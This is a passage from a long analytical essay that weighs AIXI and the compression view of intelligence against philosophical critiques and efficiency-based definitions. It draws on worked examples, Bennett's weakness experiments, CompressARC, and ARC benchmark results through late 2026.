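The argument relies on distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what its premises already contain, so true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Induction goes beyond its premises, from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it lacks that guarantee. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, means proposing a new hypothesis because it would explain something surprising.

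Following Hume, Negarestani first argues that no inference can both add content, as induction does, and preserve truth, as deduction does. Claiming only that a conclusion is probable doesn't avoid the problem. If a statement such as "the evidence makes this hypothesis 98 per cent probable" follows from logic and the definition of the probabilities, it implies nothing about the future. If it does imply something about the future, past evidence can't establish it. In the 0101 example, the figure of 64/65 for the next symbol follows from two program lengths and Bayes' rule, so the calculation would be just as correct if the next symbol were going to be 1.

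Hutter could accept all of this. Abduction doesn't guarantee true conclusions either, and deduction guarantees them, given true premises, only because they add nothing to those premises. A mind that combined induction, abduction and deduction would be no safer than one that used induction alone if the world's regularities suddenly changed.

Negarestani then extends the doubt to the past. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. An inductive agent assumes that its records are accurate. AIXI avoids the problem because its history is exact by definition, but a machine that stores its memories in physical hardware can't assume its history is exact.

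The next difficulty is whether anyone can write induction down as a formal procedure. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" suggests that evidence favours one prediction over another only relative to a vocabulary, and Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Negarestani adds Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute. An agent that runs on a formal model of induction therefore can't settle every question about that model. Negarestani thinks the problem would not arise for an agent with "epistemic multimodality", which uses induction, deduction and abduction, and works with the meanings of concepts as well as their form.

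This step is the weakest because a machine that combined several methods would still be a program, so Gödel's theorem would apply to it too. If the combination were not a program, nobody could build it, so it could not serve as Negarestani's alternative.

His treatment of simplicity is stronger. He accepts it as a practical tool for an inquirer who knows the context, but not as a general sign of truth. When two theories conflict, the false one may be simpler in some contexts, and it may even make sense of questions that the true one can't pose. Defenders of Solomonoff answer that his theorem proves the reliability of a preference for short programs. Negarestani replies that this proof is circular:

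1. The predictors that favour short programs are the same predictors as the mixtures over all effective sources, where "effective" means roughly "computable".
2. Such a mixture converges on the truth if the source is effective.
3. The theorem therefore says only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable when the source is effective.

The proof of the error bound supports him. It requires the true source to have positive weight in the mixture, but it works however that weight was assigned. Suppose we swapped the weights in the 0101 example, so that the 16-bit program started with 64/65. If the sequence kept alternating, the predictor would lose 6.02 bits on the eleventh symbol and nothing after that, so it would still converge. A preference for short programs determines which sources the predictor learns with little loss, but the theorem gives no reason to think that those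 are the sources we will meet.

Negarestani concludes from this that general intelligence is "the selective application of compression" rather than compression itself. He doesn't describe a mechanism that would do the selecting, but an example shows why one might be needed. A doctor could compress a patient's chart by noticing that the nurse makes an entry every four hours. This pattern has nothing to do with the illness, but the doctor has to know what the chart is about to ignore it.

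AIXI has unlimited computation, so it would learn the nurse's timetable along with everything else and then plan using whatever affects reward. An agent with limited time has to choose what to model, so Negarestani's criticism holds for such agents. A narrower version of it also applies to AIXI, which judges relevance only by a numerical reward that somebody else supplies.

### Conjecture and criticism

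Karl Popper drew the more radical conclusion from Hume that scientists don't use induction at all, but guess at explanations and then try to refute them. "There is no such thing as instruction from without", he wrote, in a passage that the physicist David Deutsch quotes in an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012). Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is the best-known advocate of applying Popper's view to AI. AIXI is almost exactly what he objects to, a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas. He compares treating a general intelligence as such a machine to trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

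*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) gives the example of an early human who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To imitate this usefully, the watcher has to guess what the other person is trying to achieve. Bayes' rule can move probability between guesses the watcher already has, but it can't supply a new one.

Defenders reply that AIXI always has a hypothesis available because it includes every computable one from the start. They can draw on Deutsch's own view that a computer could in principle emulate any physical process, including a human brain producing a good idea. AIXI is also somewhat Popperian, since it learns only by eliminating programs that its history contradicts. Unlike Popper, Hutter assigns probabilities to the remaining programs.

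Enumeration replaces conjecture in AIXI, but it can't do so in any machine that we could build. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about 40 billion years, even if every test finished instantly. A real learner needs a way to find good candidates early, and AIXI's formula doesn't provide one. Deutsch's point about novel guesses is therefore right about real learners, though wrong about the ideal one.

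Popper and the philosopher David Miller also tried to show in the 1980s that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, interviews Deutsch, who endorses the proof. Legg's three coins (double-headed, double-tailed and fair, each with probability 1/3) make it easy to follow. One toss comes up heads, and the theory "the coin is double-headed" rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Popper and Miller split this theory into two statements which together amount to it:

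- "The coin is double-headed or the toss was heads" follows from the evidence, and rises from 1/2 to 1.
- "The coin is double-headed or the toss was not heads" is, in their view, what the theory adds to the evidence. It falls from 5/6 to 2/3.

The proof's arithmetic is correct, but a Bayesian can still learn about things not yet seen. The probability that the next toss will be heads rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and the next toss lies beyond the evidence by any ordinary standard.

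### Explanations that are false, or fit too easily

Deutsch makes a shorter and more damaging argument in *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*. He starts from the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. The negation of this theory explains nothing. Yet if the quality that science tries to increase were a probability, the negation would have whatever share of it the theory lacked. The obvious reply is that the negation is just the sum of all the other hypotheses, not a rival explanation. This part of the argument does not apply to AIXI, because each of its hypotheses is a program and the negation of a program is not a program.

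Deutsch then points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other. Their conjunction has probability zero, yet it embodies some understanding of the world. He also expects better theories to replace both eventually, so if insight means assigning high probability to the true program, today's physicists have almost none.

Compression handles this case better than probability does. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, observes that Newton's law of gravity doesn't explain the quantum fluctuations of an apple's atoms, but still greatly reduces the number of bits needed to record how apples fall. A program that contains Newton's law and a list of corrections is far shorter than the raw measurements, even though the law is false. Anyone who wants to defend Hutter's account should therefore measure insight by the bits an idea saves, not by the probability that it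 is true.

Popperians hold that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing any of its details would spoil it. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) treats generating such explanations as a key obstacle to general intelligence. The universal prior already captures some of this. After the ten symbols 0101010101, the program "repeat 01 five times, then print 1 forever" is easy to vary, because "six times" or "seven times" would fit just as well. Each version needs extra bits to specify its arbitrary number, so the prior gives it less weight than "repeat 01".

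The two standards differ on what an explanation is for. *Book Review*, an online essay on Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes him as saying that scientific explanations "are about reality, most of which does not consist of anyone's experiences". AIXI scores programs only by their length and the experiences they output. A program that computes the night sky may well simulate stars, since that could be the shortest way to get all the observations right. But if another program of the same length moved dots across a dome and always output the same observations, AIXI would give it equal weight. Hutter would see nothing left to know, while Deutsch would say that one program is true and the other is not. No amount of predictive success can settle that disagreement.

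### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related case about language models in *LLMs can't jump*, which 冷眸 (2026) translates into Chinese and comments on in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy grants that the models are good at induction and deduction but says they lack abduction. His example is general relativity. When Einstein began working on it, Newton's theory had only tiny errors, which astronomers blamed on undiscovered planets. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to reduce. In Zahavy's account, Einstein arrived at general relativity by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating lift would feel.

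Zahavy argues against Schmidhuber's view in particular, and Schmidhuber uses the same theory, general relativity, as an example of compression because it compactly explains deviations from Newton's predictions. Zahavy is right that those deviations were small, but a shorter description can remove coincidences as well as errors. In Newton's physics, the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on are separate quantities that happen to be equal. In Einstein's theory, they are the same quantity.

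The missing error signal matters for a learner that improves one model by small steps. AIXI doesn't need that signal to get from Newton's theory to Einstein's, because it gives weight to a program containing general relativity from the first cycle. Zahavy's objection, like Deutsch's, concerns how a limited mind finds a hypothesis.

### Causes and "what if" questions

Zahavy thinks future systems will need models of the physical world in which they can act and ask what would have happened otherwise. Many philosophers and computer scientists regard this ability as a central part of understanding. For example, someone can predict storms by knowing that a falling barometer precedes them, but understanding barometers also means knowing that pushing the needle down won't cause a storm.

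A pure predictor can miss what causes what. Suppose that air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm. One program models it this way, and another models the needle as the cause of the storm. As long as nobody touches the barometer, both programs print the same observations.

AIXI is better placed because its programs take the agent's actions as inputs. The two programs give different outputs for the action "push the needle", so a single push eliminates one of them. Before pushing, the agent can compute what each program predicts. AIXI's formula also treats the action as coming from outside the environment, so the choice to push is not itself evidence about the weather. Defenders are therefore right that AIXI answers questions of the form "what will happen if I do this?"

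Questions about what would have happened are harder. In a simple version of Legg's coin game, a player calls heads on a single toss and loses, and the question is whether tails would have won. In one possible program, a random bit determines how the coin lands, so tails would have won. In another, the bit determines whether the player loses, and the coin lands accordingly, so tails would also have lost. Both programs make winning and losing equally likely whatever the player calls. Since nobody can call the same toss twice, even a million games would not change the programs' relative probabilities.

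AIXI's action formula uses programs that output definite histories, so one could estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently by rerunning each surviving program with a different action and averaging the answers. The result would depend on the programs' lengths, not on anything the agent had observed. In the version of the theory where each hypothesis is a probability distribution, programs that give different answers can become the same hypothesis, and the question then has no answer. Hutter can reply that this does no harm because the answer could never affect a reward. But people ask such questions when they assign blame or credit, and AIXI's equations don't specify how to answer them.

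Some "what if" questions also don't correspond to any action, such as what would happen if gravity were twice as strong. A physicist can answer this by changing one constant and keeping the rest of the theory. AIXI's programs are strings of bits with no labelled parts, and nothing in the model identifies which bits represent gravity. The short program may contain everything needed for an answer, but the agent has no procedure for making the change, so the defenders' reply does not refute this criticism.

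### Insight as a sudden event

Psychologists use "insight" for a sudden change in how a person represents a problem. A standard example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Most people start by placing dominoes in their heads and make little progress. Then some notice the colours. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. It now seems obvious to the solver that the dominoes can't cover the board, though the solver has received no new information about it.

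AIXI has nothing like this. Its probabilities can change abruptly, but only in response to new data. If the eleventh symbol in the 0101 example is a 1, the longer program's probability jumps from 1/65 to 1. Between observations AIXI's beliefs don't change, because they depend only on the history, and in the model all the computation is already done. AIXI therefore never starts with a worse view of the board that more thought could improve.

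Hutter and Samuel Rathmanner wrote that Solomonoff induction "gives us new insights into the mechanics of our own thinking". The mathematician Olle Häggström complained that their article didn't contain a single example. It is hard to think of one they could have given for the chessboard kind of insight.

Jürgen Schmidhuber has an answer for agents with limited computation. He proposes that such an agent should reward itself whenever it learns to compress its history better:

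$$r_{int}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big)$$

Here $h(\le t+1)$ is everything the agent has experienced up to time $t+1$, $p(t)$ and $p(t+1)$ are its old and new compressors, and $C$ is the number of bits a compressor needs. Both compressors have to work on the same history, so the reward $r_{int}$ measures only what the agent has learned about it. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large gain a "discovery". He doesn't use the word "insight", but a sudden large gain on unchanged data is a natural translation of the psychologists' idea.

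In the earlier vocabulary example, a learner might store every name separately, using 10,000 bits, and only later notice that a single list of 1,000 bits is enough. Ignoring the few extra bits of program, its reward is the 9,000 bits saved. It gets no further reward for seeing the same objects again.

The formula also explains why some things are dull. The compressor can't improve on a dark room, because it is already completely predictable, or on a screen of random noise, because it is completely unpredictable. Schmidhuber's first curious system, in 1990, was rewarded for prediction errors, and he later recognised that such a system could get stuck on noise. The 1991 version was rewarded for improving its predictions instead.

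The colour argument for the chessboard saves time more than storage. Schmidhuber has a second measure for such cases, $C = \ell(p) + \log \tau$, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length and $\tau$ is its running time. With logarithms to base 2, halving the running time lowers $C$ by one bit. If a search through domino placements took $2^{40}$ steps and the colour argument took $2^{10}$ (both numbers are invented), noticing the colours would lower $C$ by 30 bits, apart from any difference in program length.

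Schmidhuber's account of insight as progress in compression is the best one the compression view has, but it implies that AIXI never has an insight. AIXI would already have all the knowledge that insights lead to. An ideal compressor finds the shortest description of any history, so it can never improve its compression of data it has seen, and its reward for progress would always be zero. Schmidhuber accepts that a universal agent would find out for itself whether curiosity was useful. He wants to build the drive into limited agents because they lack the resources to discover it.

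The curiosity reward also comes close to the selection Negarestani wanted, since it directs a learner towards data it can still make sense of. But it treats all kinds of regularity alike. The nurse's timetable would earn a reward until the learner had mastered it, and so would a repeated string of the sort gzip finds. A gain in bits measures how much an insight compresses the data, but not whether the learner now sees the problem in a new way or has only removed some repetition.

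### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, though several of these critics had expected machines trained on prediction only to rearrange what people already knew. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and the proof on 20 November of the Riemann hypothesis about the prime numbers. A computer has verified the Riemann proof, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

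These arguments were new, so the systems did not copy them. This refutes the claim that a system trained largely on prediction cannot produce new ideas. It less clearly refutes Zahavy, who had accepted that AI can prove theorems from given axioms. The sociologist Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, also treats mathematics as a closed space with fixed rules, where computers may well find things that people can't. He contrasts it with science, where researchers first have to agree on what counts as data. BACON, a program from the 1980s, rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but only from figures that already fitted them.

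This defence involves a larger concession than it seems to, because the fixed rules of a proof do not determine its useful definitions and intermediate steps, and finding those takes something very like a conjecture. The proofs also do not affect the narrower claim about science, that a system must also be able to invent the concepts in which it records its observations.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object on different grounds. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs haven't given people that insight. This is a reasonable demand to make of mathematics as a human activity. But people's lack of insight doesn't show whether the system that found the proof understood it, just as a student can be confused by a lecturer who understands the material.

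People also chose the problems. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to their field rather than wait to see what AI does to it. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), a colleague argues that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts.

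The charge doesn't fit Deutsch, who wrote in 2019 that a general intelligence would have to create its own objectives. In 2025 he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that a future model would pass if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it found the solution. A proof of a conjecture from 1859 is not evidence about whether a model could explain its choice of problem. AIXI would not need to explain such a choice, because its objective is always the reward.

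The proofs are weaker evidence for Hutter's account of understanding than they first appear. Developers of today's leading models first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever leads to successful answers. Systems that look for proofs also tend to produce many attempts and discard those that fail a check. Prediction supplies the candidates, but the results also depend on reward and search. A Popperian could describe the same procedure as conjecture and criticism. AIXI also combines a predictor with rewards and a search, so the results fit Hutter's model of an agent quite well. But they do not show that prediction alone would have been enough, as his equation of understanding with compression would require.

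## The view that intelligence is efficient learning with limited data and computation

The AI systems behind the proofs of 2026 had to find promising ideas before their computing time ran out. AIXI never has this problem because its computation is unlimited. Three researchers make scarcity central to their definitions of intelligence: Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning program called NARS; François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI; and Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University. They disagree about what is scarce, and only Wang's definition excludes AIXI outright.

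### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed memory and processing power. It has to work in real time, so a new problem can arrive at any moment and may have a deadline. It also has to be open to any input, including input that contradicts its existing beliefs.

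AIXI meets only part of this description because it lacks knowledge but not resources. It has to discover what kind of environment it is in, but in Hutter's model the environment waits while the agent works out its next action, however long that takes. Wang therefore sees AIXI as solving a different problem, in which the agent doesn't have to choose what to think about, rather than as a perfect intelligence that real machines approach.

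Wang's alternative is a program called NARS, which stores each belief with a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and a confidence that grows with the amount of evidence. In the standard version, $n$ pieces of evidence give a confidence of $n/(n+1)$. After four ravens, all black, the belief that ravens are black would have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. One white raven would lower the frequency to 0.8 and raise the confidence to about 0.83. NARS can make this update without knowing what other theories of ravens exist, whereas Bayes' rule requires a sum over all rival hypotheses. NARS also ranks its open questions and spends more time on the urgent ones.

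Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, prefers Wang's definition to Legg and Hutter's and argues that Wang's implies the ability to satisfy goals in many environments anyway. But if we kept moving NARS to faster computers, it would answer more and more questions well and then, oddly, stop counting as intelligent under Wang's definition once no question exceeded its resources. A defender of the definition can reply that nobody calls a pocket calculator intelligent for multiplying perfectly, because a procedure that always works leaves nothing to adapt. This reply is fair for multiplication but less convincing for AIXI, which still has to learn everything about its world from experience.

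### Chollet: skill for the information spent

Chollet set out his definition in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, a system can become excellent at almost any fixed task without being able to learn the next one. He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. In condensed notation, his formula is

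$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\, w_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

$T$ is a task within some chosen scope, and $w_T$ is the value we attach to reaching a required level of skill at it. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability. The fraction does most of the work:

- $GD_{T,C}$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the shortest program for the training examples leaves out.
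- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had before training.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the relevant information that the system gained during training.

All of these are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities. Suppose a task's shortest good solution takes 100 bits, and the shortest program for the training examples lacks 40 of those bits, so the difficulty is 0.4. One system starts with 10 relevant bits and gains 30 from training, while another starts with 70 and gains 10. Both reach the required skill, but the first scores $0.4/(0.1+0.3) = 1$ and the second $0.4/(0.7+0.1) = 0.5$.

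Legg–Hutter intelligence adds up reward without any such denominator, so an agent built with a stored answer for each of a million simple environments would get full credit for all of them. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the same point with a lookup table of action sequences, which would succeed in every environment it covers and fail in any other. Chollet also thinks a useful measure needs a limited scope, and he wants to compare machines with people on the kinds of task that people face. Legg and Hutter's sum ranges over all computable environments.

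The first complaint is only half right about Legg–Hutter intelligence. The measure already penalises slow learning, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, but it doesn't penalise prior knowledge. The complaint hardly applies to AIXI itself. As Bennett points out, AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to generalise to succeed.

AIXI fares better under Chollet's formula than under Wang's definition, because the formula takes account of the information a learner uses but ignores computation. Solomonoff's error bound suggests that AIXI's predictor needs very little data compared with the complexity of what it learns, so a learner of that kind could score extremely well if anyone could run it. Bennett counts Chollet's measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's because both use Kolmogorov complexity and equate simplicity with generality. The ARC Prize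 Foundation, which runs the contests based on Chollet's puzzles, has since taken computation into account. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the ground that "True intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently".

### Bennett: the weakest hypothesis

Wang and Chollet leave open which hypothesis an efficient learner should prefer when several fit the data. AIXI favours the shortest. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) argues for the one that rules out the least.

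Bennett has two reasons for distrusting length. The first starts from a result by Jan Leike and Hutter that AIXI's optimality depends on the universal Turing machine chosen for it. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Bennett writes the performance of an AI system as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it and $f_3$ is the world in which it succeeds or fails. Changing $f_2$ can change the result even if $f_1$ stays the same, so he considers it pointless to call software intelligent on its own. His second reason is that length is a property of a statement's form, while generality depends on what the statement does. For example, "All things are blue crabs" is short but contradicts nearly everything.

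Weakness measures what a statement leaves open. Bennett starts from a finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false. A statement $l$ is a set of such facts, $L$ is the set of all statements that could be true, and the extension of $l$ contains every statement that includes all of its facts:

$$Z_l = \{b \in L : l \subseteq b\}$$

The weakness of $l$ is the size of $Z_l$, and its description length is the number of facts in $l$. A weak statement is compatible with many ways of filling in the details.

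Bennett gives an example in which the two rules disagree. We can make it concrete by reading his symbols as facts about four-bit strings. The learner sees the first two bits and must supply the last two. Its two examples are 1111 and 0101. The vocabulary includes $j$, "the third bit equals the first", and $k$, "the fourth bit equals the second". It also includes a fact $z$. Bennett gives $z$ no meaning, but one that fits his example is "the third bit equals the first, and the second and fourth bits are both 1".

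Both $\{z\}$ and $\{j,k\}$ fit the examples. The shortest hypothesis is $\{z\}$, because it contains one fact and $\{j,k\}$ contains two. The weakest is $\{j,k\}$, because it allows the complete strings 1111, 0101, 1010 and 0000, while $\{z\}$ allows only the first two. If the next input is 10 and the task is to copy the first two bits, $\{j,k\}$ gives the correct string, 1010, and $\{z\}$ allows no answer.

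Bennett then tries to prove that weakness is the best guide in general. Suppose the known examples belong to a larger task that the learner hasn't seen. Let $A$ be the set of completions that belong to new inputs. He puts the probability that a hypothesis $h$ will work for the larger task at

$$p = \frac{2^{|A \cap Z_h|}}{2^{|A|}}$$

The denominator is the number of sets of new completions that might be correct, and he assumes that every task is equally likely. The numerator is the number of those sets that $h$ permits. In the four-bit example there are eight completions for the new inputs 10 and 00. The copying rule permits two of them and $\{z\}$ permits none, so the probabilities are 4/256 and 1/256, and the copying rule, which is the weaker of the two, is four times as likely to generalise.

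The example is weaker evidence against AIXI than it seems. It counts the fact $z$ as short only because its vocabulary has a single word for a complicated condition. In a language without that word, $z$ would be written "$j$ and $k$, and the second bit is 1", which is longer than "$j$ and $k$", and the two rules would agree. AIXI measures the length of whole programs, which must define any special words that the universal Turing machine lacks. Bennett acknowledges in the 2022 paper that he can't compare weakness with Kolmogorov complexity directly, and he uses description length as the closest substitute.

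The proof also has a problem, because Bennett's formula seems to count a hypothesis as successful when it merely permits the right answers. Suppose the vocabulary had a word for "if the second bit is 1, the last two bits copy the first two". This rule fits both examples and allows ten of the sixteen strings, including all eight completions for the new inputs, so the formula gives it a probability of 1. Yet the rule doesn't determine how to complete 10, since it allows both 1010 and 1011. By Bennett's own definition, a hypothesis succeeds only if it allows exactly the correct completions. For any given set of inputs, each hypothesis therefore solves one task, whether it is weak or strong. If all combinations of inputs and correct completions were equally likely, the three rules would be equally likely to succeed.

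Weakness might still work well in practice if the vocabulary leaves out such empty rules. Bennett tested this on binary addition and multiplication. Each string had four bits of input followed by four bits of output, so each operation had sixteen correct strings. In each trial, his program drew some of the sixteen as examples and built the weakest and the shortest hypotheses from them. One of the eight bits was then missing from every string, and each hypothesis had to restore it. A hypothesis passed only if it reproduced all sixteen correct strings and no others. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

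| Operation | Examples given | Weakest passed | Shortest passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

With 14 examples, the difference is far larger than the margins of error, which are about 10 percentage points for addition and 5 or 6 for multiplication. With 6 examples of addition, there is no real difference. Bennett summarises the results as a rate between 1.1 and 5 times as high, but the factor of five comes from comparing 5 per cent with 1 per cent. His 2025 survey gives the same range as a "110-500% improvement", although 1.1 times the rate is an improvement of 10 per cent. He also reports the average share of correct strings that each hypothesis recovered, which was 98 per cent against 91 for addition with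 14 examples. This measure favours weak hypotheses because it does not penalise a hypothesis for also allowing wrong strings.

The pass rates are evidence that counting symbols in a small logical language is a poor way to choose a hypothesis, but they don't show how a universal prior would do on the same strings. Choosing hypotheses by weakness also doesn't remove the need for efficiency. Bennett's prior is computable because the vocabulary is finite, but the number of possible statements can double with every added fact. He concludes that the vocabulary has to stay small for the search to be feasible, so someone has to choose it well.

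### What CompressARC achieved with one puzzle at a time

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, every object moves one square to the right, except its bottom and right edges. The rules draw on ideas that most people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines can start from roughly the same priors. The original set has 400 public training puzzles, 400 for evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept secret.

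The puzzles can also test the compression view. If insight means finding a short description, a program that compresses the example grids well should also produce the missing grid. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) describes an early search for the grid models that gave the shortest descriptions, with 30 seconds per puzzle. The search solved 29 of the training puzzles but only 6 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, or 1.5 per cent.

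Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, did much better with a system called CompressARC. It is a neural network with 76,000 weights that starts from random values for every puzzle and learns from nothing but that puzzle. The network receives random numbers and turns them into colour probabilities for every square of every grid, including the missing one. The training then reduces the sum of two costs:

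1. the bits needed to specify the random numbers, which carry the information particular to this puzzle;
2. the bits needed to correct the network's guesses for the known grids.

The missing grid adds nothing to the length of the compressed description, because any answer is allowed there. The network fills it with whatever follows from its description of the rest.

After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles and 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation set, which suggests that using a neural network does not by itself explain CompressARC's result.

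In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network had copied the dividing lines. By step 200 it was drawing blobs of colour bounded by the lines, and by step 350 most boxes had the correct colours. Liao and Gu then examined the 18 groups of numbers in which the network could store information. Fourteen no longer held any. The other four held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. They call this a lucky run, because in some repetitions one of those four groups also lost its information, and the network then usually missed the answer.

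This is better evidence for the compression view than the scores of large language models, because the network had no earlier training from which it could have remembered similar puzzles. But Liao and Gu helped it in another way, by designing it so that recolouring, rotating or reflecting a puzzle makes no difference to how well it learns, and by giving it operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one square. They used the training puzzles to improve this design. In Chollet's terms, the system has almost no experience but substantial priors. It can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one, because its layers lack an operation for long extensions.

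CompressARC also doesn't find short programs in the literal sense, because the description lengths it minimises leave out the network's weights. At two bytes each, the weights would fill 152 kilobytes, while a grid of 30 by 30 squares in ten colours takes less than half a kilobyte. The network does describe each puzzle briefly, but decoding that description requires the weights, which the network learns along the way.

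### Where the ARC benchmarks stand in late 2026

Systems with more prior training have outscored CompressARC from the start. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 87.5 per cent on a partly private set of the original puzzles in 2024. On the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which gave it third place among the papers of 2025. The best entry in that year's main contest scored 24 per cent.

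On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles with a system that runs offline. People can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training, but this version of the test no longer clearly separates them from the best machines.

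ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out both how the game works and what counts as winning. At the launch, people scored 100 per cent and the best AI models 0.26 per cent (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* gives both figures). By December the models' scores depended heavily on the software around them:

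| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The developers' versions also preserve its reasoning between moves. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the surrounding software with the higher September score. The difference in scores supports Bennett's complaint about judging software alone, since the same weights produced both results. It also fits Wang's view, because the better setup adds a way to use limited memory. AIXI has its whole history available at every step, so this ability does not count toward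 intelligence under its definition.

These percentages measure skill rather than intelligence as Chollet defines it, because they leave out the denominator of his formula. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent cost $26,000 in computation, not counting its training on a large part of what people have written. Small systems show how different a ranking by efficiency might look. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half and matched networks that had led their class a year before. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for rules that compress a puzzle, with hand-written pattern detectors guiding the search, although the paper has a section headed "Compression Is Not All You Need". The program scored 13.33 per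 cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time, or $0.000035, per puzzle.

Chollet's claim that a system can be skilled without learning efficiently holds up well here. His puzzles have been less successful at detecting efficient learning, since systems with enough prior training and computation eventually solved them too. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

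### Is AIXI still the right target under limits?

Defenders of AIXI can accept nearly all of this, because they treat the model as a goal and leave efficiency to engineering. Özkural (2018) takes this position in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*. He concludes that any agent that learns from reward must approximate AIXI, and he expects errors to fall dramatically as a system comes closer to Solomonoff induction. But he also lists requirements that AIXI doesn't supply, including practical algorithms, a memory that builds up skills from task to task, and reusable modules.

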